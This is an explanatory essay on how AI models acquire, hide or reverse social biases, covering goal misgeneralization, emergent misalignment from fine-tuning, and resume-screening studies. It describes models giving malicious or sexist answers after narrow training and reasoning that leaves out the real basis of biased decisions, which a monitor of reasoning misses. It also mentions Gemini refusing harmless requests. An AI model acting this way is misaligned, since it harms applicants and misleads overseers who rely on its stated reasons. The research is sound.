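*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored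 the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same amount in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agent made this mistake much less often when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition that also covers language models. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behavior there accomplishes a different task. "Capable" means that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the intended task well. The definition does not require the model to want anything or to represent a goal. In one example, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the right response was to ask the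 user for the values of two unknown letters and then do a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

An agent that skillfully follows the wrong rule can do worse than one that stops working. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit a series of colored spheres by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent followed it skillfully and kept losing points, whereas an agent that had stopped working would have scored about zero. Improving an agent's predictions may not help, as with the health-care algorithm. It can even make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

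The term fits some biased classifiers better than others. Langosco and colleagues see a resemblance to models that use unreliable cues, but they note that capability and goal are hard to separate in a system that only labels things. On the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a model that had learned to classify scenery instead of birds would mislabel nearly every waterbird on land. The ordinary model correctly labeled 60 percent of the group it did worst on, so it must have been using the birds as well as the scenery. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the ordinary training early, that figure was 6.7 percent, and the model behaved almost as if its task were to recognize scenery.

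The same distinction could help an employer. A screening model that needed only a few corrective examples to rank women accurately could already do so and had been following another rule, while one that needed thousands probably lacked the ability.

### From animal breeding to gender equality

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models on sound advice about animals produced a bias, which a few corrective examples could remove.

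Breeders routinely select animals by sex, but selecting people in the same way would be wrong. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write 1,000 training questions with answers on such breeding topics and 1,000 test questions about people. They discarded the training answers that an AI judge rated as misaligned, generally under 1 percent. One training question is about how a breeding coordinator should decide which candidates to match, defer or remove from a pairing list. The corresponding test question is about how the coordinator of a mentorship program can prevent records of gender and kinship from leading to discrimination.

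The team then fine-tuned four open models on the breeding examples, which means they trained the existing models further on this smaller set. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers to the test questions from 0 to 100 for coherence and for misalignment. An answer counted as coherent if it scored above 50, and as misaligned if it scored 70 or more. The team also asked a standard set of eight broad questions designed to reveal general misalignment.

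| Model | Misaligned on gender equality, before | Misaligned on gender equality, after | Misaligned on broad questions, before | Misaligned on broad questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Setting the misalignment threshold anywhere from 50 to 90 changed the percentages but not the pattern. Fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The researchers trained other copies of the models on acceptable examples about preserving research data or about dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs. These copies gave misaligned answers to only 0.9 to 5.3 percent of the gender questions, but they had other problems. For example, models that had learned to recommend keeping research data also recommended keeping app users' private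 data, and their rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent.

The test questions deliberately shared vocabulary with the training questions, so the models might just have been responding to familiar words. To check this, the researchers had an AI model reword the test questions as differently as possible while keeping their meaning. In another version, it also avoided the 20 words or word fragments that most strongly triggered the learned responses. Rewording the gender questions substantially reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but left it well above the original level. In the Llama models, the reduction was smaller and less consistent.

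Developers often mix general safety examples into fine-tuning data to preserve a model's good behavior. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 of them, four times the number of breeding examples, but the gender problem remained, with only modest improvement in the Qwen models. Adding just 25 good answers to questions about gender equality among people eliminated it. Putting good examples in the prompt also almost eliminated the problem, except in Llama-3-8B. A general instruction to consider the context did not work reliably. To use the targeted remedy, developers have to know in advance which subject will go wrong, and a company that fine-tunes a model on livestock manuals is unlikely to test its advice on mentoring.

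The proposed mechanism depends on how a language model represents questions. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and transforms them layer by layer. In simplified form, a layer multiplies a representation h by a grid of parameters W. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the layer's output changes by hΔW. When a question about mentoring and a question about breeding have similar representations, ΔW changes their outputs in similar ways. The model may then answer the mentoring question the way it learned to answer the breeding question.

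Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the paired questions similarly before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning shifted both representations in similar directions. To test whether these shifts caused the misaligned answers, they took the average shift for the training questions and added it to the representations of the test questions in a model without this fine-tuning. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random shift. They also made the representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, and misalignment fell substantially in most cases. However, those models also learned the training answers less thoroughly, which may explain part of the improvement.

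This is strong evidence for the alignment view in one respect, because the models acquired a bias about people from examples that showed no such bias. The wording of the answers suggests that fine-tuning did more than release sexism the original models had already learned from human writing, which is how a supporter of the data view might explain the result. On the mentorship question, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B advised that sex should affect eligibility only when it bore on things like "reproductive status", a kind of term that breeders use but that people who discriminate in mentorship programs rarely do.

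The percentages do not measure discrimination directly. The judge marked down the mentorship answer partly for failing to recommend adequate safeguards, so some "misaligned" answers may give poor advice about equality without being sexist.

The researchers also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They selected 391 examples that involve choosing among options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. They then wrote test questions in the same form about groups of people, such as which applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee. Training on the selected examples increased misaligned answers to these questions more than training on 391 random examples from Dolly. In one test, a fine-tuned model recommended prioritizing younger applicants, even though the prompt described a fair hiring decision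 as one that should prioritize qualifications and avoid age stereotypes.

### When harmful examples have broad effects

Narrow training can also have much broader effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

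In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. The training examples in these experiments, unlike the breeding examples, were harmful, so some bad behavior was to be expected, but it spread surprisingly far.

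Some of this behavior is bigoted. Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, then asked it about gender roles. It answered that men are built for action and dominance while women play a supporting part. The study's main misalignment score combines explicitly racist or sexist statements with other harmful answers, such as endorsing crimes or expressing a desire to control people, so it doesn't measure how often the models were bigoted. The 44 questions behind the score are mostly about topics like health, dangerous activities and power, not social groups.

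### Personas or similarity to the training data

Researchers disagree about why the harm spreads. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This tool breaks the activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. Of the 2.1 million features, the one with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

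Their explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious character, which then affects answers to other questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. Removing a small set of persona-related directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

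Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, attribute the effect to similarity between the test questions and the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the representation of each of 822 questions was from the center of the training data. After training, questions closer to the center tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance grew. In the original models, it was −0.07.

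Li and colleagues argue that distance would matter less if fine-tuning simply gave the model an evil character. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Format also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, preserved the content but reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent across the models and datasets they tested.

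They also found no single internal direction that corresponded to misalignment in every model. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

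These findings rule out a persona that takes over equally on every question, but not one that appears mainly on questions similar to the training data. A persona could shape the harm even if similarity to the data determines where it appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also suggest in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that more than one factor is involved. They found that the representations of questions before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful the answers later became, and concluded that the particular training data must matter too.

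Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the representations of training and test questions in similar directions, much as Bakman and colleagues found for breeding and gender. This is the best evidence that emergent misalignment and context confusion share a mechanism, in which a change learned for one set of questions spreads to others that the model represents similarly. The same mechanism could spread good behavior. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The comparison with the bird and coin experiments is only an analogy, because the evidence on shifting representations comes from language models.

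Even in language models, different kinds of misalignment can spread in the same way. Bakman and colleagues found that the internal directions associated with misaligned answers about gender, privacy and physical safety were almost unrelated to one another. Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to half of the gender questions but to fewer than 2 percent of the broad ones, so its bias was not a sign of general misalignment.

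### From fine-tuning experiments to deployed models

Fine-tuning experiments can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in products. In the breeding experiment, every fine-tuning example pushed a small model toward the same kind of response, whereas commercial developers train their models on many subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow training data is an unrealistic substitute for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. This objection is weaker when a business adapts a finished model to its own narrow subject. The four models in the breeding experiment were also finished models, and they had answered nearly all the gender questions acceptably before fine-tuning.

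Emergent misalignment is less general than it first appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It emerged after the models had almost finished learning the task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training sooner. Early stopping does not always help when a model learns the wrong rule, though. In Waterbirds, it greatly reduced the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy.

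Evidence from human-written data is mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real code with security flaws and people's incorrect answers to math problems, among other material. Fewer than 1 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, as long as the models remained coherent. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The Dolly examples also came from an existing dataset, but the researchers chose them because they resembled the unfair choices in the test.

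These experiments suggest that an employer could miss a bias if it inspected the training examples one at a time or relied on a general safety score. The breeding examples looked acceptable, and the models trained on them did well on the broad questions. The bias appeared only when the researchers asked about gender equality among people. None of the experiments measured how a deployed hiring model treats applicants.

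## Post-training that hides or reverses a bias

Developers train models to treat social groups fairly, mostly in post-training, when people or other models rate the answers. A rater who reads one answer at a time will notice an insult to a social group, but won't notice that applicants with certain names get slightly fewer interviews. That difference shows up only in a comparison of many decisions about otherwise identical applicants. Post-training can therefore change what a model writes about a group without making its decisions about that group's members fairer, and it may even reverse the bias in those decisions.

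### Polite answers and prejudiced associations

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The models chose more negative adjectives for the speakers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models also convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the models chose much more favorable adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved these explicit descriptions but not the associations with the dialect, so the gap between the two had widened. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

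Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar split in 2025 by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people sort words together, such as women's names with words about the home. Bai's team had eight language models pair words like these and then choose between people, for example which of two applicants should be a supervisor and which should do clerical work. All eight models had gone through post-training meant to align them with human values. They did well on direct questions about stereotypes, but their pairings and choices still followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

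A model can also do well on direct questions by not answering them. BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, lets a model reply that it cannot tell. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 refused 98 percent of the time in Bai's research.

### Preferences behind a refusal

Himelstein and colleagues investigated how models would answer if they didn't refuse. They wrote 4,800 questions, each asking which of ten groups best fits a description. Some descriptions were flattering ("a strong job candidate"), some damning ("a healthcare scammer") and some neutral ("a person who drinks water"). The groups came from 16 categories, such as nationality and religion. The unmodified open model Qwen-14B gave a valid answer to only 13 percent of the questions, even with repeated attempts. When the researchers altered the internal activity associated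 with refusing, the figure rose to 94 percent.

Many of the new answers were crude stereotypes. Qwen-14B disproportionately associated Muslims with terrorism and picked overweight people for most of the negative descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B named Americans as the strongest job candidates 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an even choice among ten nationalities. All ten models in the study departed from an even choice.

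Altering a model's internal activity might create biases as well as reveal them, so the researchers ran several checks. They derived the alteration from prompts that did not mention social groups, and it barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's bias scores on BBQ. They also found that, before any alteration, Llama-2-7B's internal activity already differed between the answers it would later favor and those it would not.

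The percentages probably exaggerate the strength of the preferences. A model that has to name one group may name the same one every time, even if its preference is slight. Refusing to name the nationality most prone to fraud is the right response. The finding matters more for tasks where the model cannot refuse, such as screening job applicants, where the employer expects a decision on each one.

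### Gaps that appear in realistic conditions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models as resume screeners. They took 111 real resumes from the information technology field and varied only the names, to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and male or female. They prompted the model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. The prompt also included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to detailed principles for fair hiring.

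In this simple setting the warnings seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models and almost zero in the commercial models. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt and the same warnings in place, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

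The largest gaps, averaged over the four warnings, were about 12 percentage points. With a gap of that size, a model that interviewed 40 of every 100 white applicants would interview 52 of every 100 Black applicants with the same resumes. Some combinations of model, company and warning produced gaps of up to 15 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Human employers have tended to do the reverse, at least on race. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a well-known experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in which resumes with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the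 gaps stayed about the same size when they removed those phrases.

The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. An employer could therefore test a tool, find no bias, and then bring the bias back by adding a sentence about high standards.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. When the researchers added a line about membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous resumes, models favored applicants connected with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory.

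Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a justification. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been through extra training in reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the model's decision for 63 resumes, and in all 63 cases it explained both decisions without referring to race or gender. A bias that changes a model's decision but does not appear in its written reasoning is called unverbalized bias. Some safety researchers hope to catch misbehavior by monitoring written reasoning, but a monitor would have missed the bias in this experiment.

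If developers had already trained these models to treat names fairly, as Karvonen and Marks suppose, the result looks like a generalization failure. The models behaved well on prompts like those in existing bias tests but not on more realistic ones. But the experiment varied the prompt, not the training, so it cannot show that post-training caused the gaps or determined their direction.

### Editing race and gender out of the model's activity

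Warnings in the prompt had failed, but a change inside the model worked much better. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal representations. To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a separate set of invented scenarios through each open model. They took the average representation for white people and the average for Black people, and used the scaled difference between them as the direction u. While the model was screening resumes, they replaced each representation v with

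v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose white people average 4 along this direction and Black people average 2. Then b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant to 3 while leaving the rest of the representation unchanged. The researchers made the same correction for gender, in every layer and for every piece of the text.

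The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It changed the average interview rate by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers found the race direction without using any college names. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and were not just responding to its prestige or location.

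An employer can use this method only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which commercial developers rarely give. The experiment was also simpler than actual hiring, because most prompts had no detailed job description and all the resumes came from one field.

### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search, so nobody has to list the biases first. Its program shows a language model 30 sample applications and prompts it for features that might sway a decision. For each feature, the program writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the feature and one that plays it down or removes it. Another model rejects features whose two versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42 percent of the features. The model under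 test then decides on both versions.

Only the applications on which the two decisions differ count as evidence. Let n₁ be the number accepted only with the feature and n₂ the number accepted only without it. A standard statistical test, McNemar's, uses the quantity

(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

which is large when the flips go mostly in one direction. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, 60 succeed only with a woman's name and 30 only with a man's. The effect is 3 percentage points and the test gives 10, a result that chance alone would produce about 0.16 percent of the time. Most researchers would accept this if they had tested a single feature. The program tests many, so it divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of features. With 50 features the threshold is 0.1 percent, and this result would not pass.

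For a feature that passes, Arcuschin and colleagues call the bias unverbalized if the model cites the feature in its reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant counts as citing it.

They tested seven models on three tasks. The table gives the number of models in which the search found each kind of unverbalized bias.

| Task | Applications | Favoring women | Favoring racial or ethnic minorities | Other unverbalized biases |
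|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing job applicants | 1,336 | 5 models | 5 models | Spanish ability (1 model) |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | 5 models | 2 models | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admitting students | 1,500 | 3 models | 4 models | None |

No gender bias in the table favored men, and no racial or ethnic bias favored the majority. Most of the hiring effects were between 3 and 5 points, smaller than the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because all the models had to reason before deciding.

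A model can adapt its reasoning to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the applicant's debts as too high for the income when it rejected the application, but said good credit outweighed the same debts when it approved it. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

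To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favor certain features and either hide or state its reason. The search detected 85 percent of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all of the stated ones. About a third of the detected biases had confidence intervals that included zero, so individual entries in the table deserve some caution. The search also doesn't determine whether a bias is wrongful. A bank might more easily defend considering how clearly an applicant writes than considering the applicant's religion.

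### When the direction changes

Language models have not always favored women and Black applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favored white and male applicants. Its rate of yes answers was 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. Ten of the twelve newer models significantly favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two had no clear gender gap. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already described a "reverse" gender bias in resume scoring and called it overdebiasing.

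One would expect this pattern if developers had noticed an early bias and overcorrected for it in post-training. But the newer models were also trained on different text, which may have leaned the same way. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the same model before and after post-training.

The reversal does not extend to every group. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented resumes in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found the worst discrimination against Black men. They studied models that retrieve resumes by comparing them with a job description, so raters had no written opinions about groups to correct.

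The older pattern can persist outside the United States. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 resumes for jobs in Singapore. The resumes had no names but mentioned languages, hobbies, activities and volunteer work associated with particular groups, such as Mandarin or Malay, or building computers or baking. Across 18 models, Chinese and Caucasian men did best overall, while Malay and Indian women generally ranked near the bottom. A hobby can hint at a relevant skill, but the Chinese version still won most often in a further test of four models where the resumes differed only in the language listed. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the disparities and, on average, made them slightly larger.

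Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small open models candidate profiles that explicitly stated gender or race. Job advertisements and titles that emphasized competition and dominance lowered the models' recommendations for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for non-white candidates.

Developers may have corrected the biases that their own tests measured, often using American names, and the correction may not have carried over to hobbies in Singapore or to the wording of an advertisement. This would be another generalization failure, but the explanation is a guess because the studies used different models and tasks.

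Features unrelated to any group can affect a model's choices even more than group membership does. *Fragile preferences* reports that when GPT-4o-mini compared a man and a woman, it chose the woman 54.8 percent of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position on the page 92.8 percent of the time. Auditors who always listed the man first could easily mistake this position bias for a gender bias.

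### An average that conceals opposite gaps

The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues covered only technology jobs, so they could not show whether the preference for women depends on the occupation. *Automating Inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) used six language models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write 35,280 resumes for 98 US occupations. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) explains, the researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random and separated differences in how the models wrote resumes from differences in how they judged them.

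Averaged over all occupations, men and women received almost the same screening scores because two opposite gaps nearly canceled out. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where they hold more than 80 percent.

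A 2.7 percent difference in scores can matter in hiring because screening turns scores into a yes or a no. In a simulation of the first round of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

The bias had two sources. The models wrote more about being friendly and helping colleagues in women's resumes than in men's. A separate program could identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender. The models also scored the same resume differently when only the stated gender changed. A woman who used a model to write her resume and was then screened by another model could lose points for both reasons. Stanford (2025) describes related research in which ChatGPT's resumes made women appear younger and less experienced than men.

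When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that averaged 1.6 percent lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When the prompt indicated gender through names instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. The way a test signals gender can therefore change its result, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed.

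Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests another reason in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He argues that AI mirrors the labor market, penalizing whichever gender is in the minority in an occupation. If so, studies that average over different mixes of occupations will find different biases, or none.

This result favors the data view under the tests set out for the rival explanations, because the direction of the bias follows the existing division of jobs and the pattern appeared in models from six developers. It also suggests that post-training could fail unnoticed, since a developer who aimed for equal average scores could reach that target while leaving applicants worse off in most occupations. The experiments were in English and involved no real applicants, so they do not show how many women have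 lost interviews.

Asking the models to be neutral left most of the bias in place. Carrasco Farré reports that asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, regardless of occupation. Detailed information about education and experience made the resumes less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

### Overcorrection in Google's image generator

The best-known case of overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for images of German soldiers from the Second World War or the founders of the United States received images that included Black and Asian people. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players, for instance,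 may want to see people of different backgrounds. The company had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Here, showing a varied group of people was a proxy for fair representation. The proxy worked for football players but not for historical subjects. A human illustrator given the same instruction would have understood that it did not apply to Nazi soldiers, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker understands that she shouldn't break the vase. Google did not publish an experiment separating the effects of training from those of any instructions added to users' requests, so the case is weaker evidence about post-training than about badly specified goals.

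The error was obvious from a single picture, and Google acted within weeks of launching the feature. A preference of a few percentage points in hiring is much harder to notice, because nobody can see it in one decision and each rejected applicant receives a plausible reason.

### Silence without intent

In the experiments, a model that never mentions race decides differently when the applicant's name changes. Ordinary training could produce this behavior in a model with no aim to deceive, so the experiments don't establish that the model knows its real reason, even though we would usually suspect this of a person who gave a false reason for rejecting an applicant.

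Consider what a rater rewards. An explanation that cites an applicant's race as a reason for an interview will get a low rating, so training makes such explanations rarer. The bias in the decision is harder to penalize. For a resume x, it is

P(yes | x, name A) − P(yes | x, name B)

or the difference between the chances of an interview under two names. A rater who sees the resume under only one name cannot observe this difference. Either decision may look reasonable, especially for a borderline applicant, so the rating gives training no reason to make the two probabilities equal. The result is a model that has learned to leave race out of its explanations but not out of its decisions.

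A model's explanation may hide a bias even without that much training. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer when the task is too difficult to do without it. Screening a resume is easier, and a model can plausibly justify either decision, so the applicant's name may affect the choice without appearing in the written reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that whether a model mentions demographic features depends on how developers train it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned them far more often than the other models Arcuschin and colleagues tested. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In university admissions it sometimes described an applicant's background as an advantage, while in loan decisions it noted the background and called it irrelevant. Grok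 still showed bias, including some biases that it mentioned and the search set aside.

More training in reasoning does not necessarily make a model more open about its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that was not. In loan decisions, their search for unverbalized biases excluded almost the same share of features for each model (97.0 and 97.2 percent) because the model had mentioned them. The search found the same number of unverbalized biases in both models, though the particular biases differed.

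Testing whether a model intends to hide a bias would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers could, for example, tell a model that nobody will read its reasoning and see whether it then starts to mention race. None of these hiring studies did this. They also don't show what the developers intended, including whether some were content with a bias in favor of groups that employers have often excluded. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to hide a bias, their search classified that bias the same way as biases that had arisen without such an instruction. This kind of search can show that a model's stated reason is incomplete, but not whether the model is concealing its reason or never learned to report it.

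## The reply that models reproduce unequal data

A model that learns to predict what people write or decide will also learn the inequalities in their writing and decisions. A biased model may therefore be one whose training worked, and on the data view the fault lies in society and its records. If this view is right, a model's biases should follow existing inequalities, as they did in the study of 98 occupations.

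### Why accurate prediction reproduces inequality

Suppose an employer interviewed 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women who had the same qualifications. Developers often train models with a penalty called log loss. If the employer accepted a share p of some type of applicant, and the model predicts acceptance with probability q, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. The best possible model therefore predicts 0.3 for the men and 0.2 for the women. A larger model or a longer record brings the predictions closer to those figures but does not narrow the gap. Language models first learn from the same kind of penalty, applied to the next word instead of a yes or no.

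The classic evidence that this happens with ordinary language comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm reads text from the web and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. To measure whether a word w is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, the researchers calculated

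s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two lists. They then compared the average s for two sets of words, such as names common among white Americans and names common among Black Americans. This copies the Implicit Association Test, with closeness in place of reaction time.

*Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the research, reports that the researchers reproduced every human result they tested. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasantness than insects were, and white-sounding names more than Black-sounding ones. Words about careers were closer to male names than words about family were. The researchers could also predict the percentage of women among US workers in 50 occupations from how close each occupation's name was to feminine words.

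These associations pass one of the tests for the data view because their size and direction follow a real inequality. Other researchers trained embeddings on a hundred years of text and found that the associations changed as women and ethnic minorities moved into new occupations. Changing the data can also change the bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that language models fine-tuned on tweets by US partisans took on the biases in the tweets.

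Princeton CITP's post goes further, concluding that "bias is meaning". It argues that an algorithm has no good way to separate a prejudice from a fact about employment or a harmless liking for flowers, so removing such associations "necessarily harms meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in a comment that gender may correlate with the word "doctor" without being part of what the word means. If he is right, removing the association would harm meaning less than the post suggests. The post recommends leaving the model's knowledge alone and adding a separate component that controls whether the system acts on it, much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases.

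### The dispute over a blurred photograph

In June 2020 a picture made with PULSE, a tool that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones, circulated on Twitter. The blurry photograph was recognizably of Barack Obama, but the sharp one showed a white man with blue eyes. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, recounts the argument that followed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the system had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to biased datasets, and other researchers joined her.

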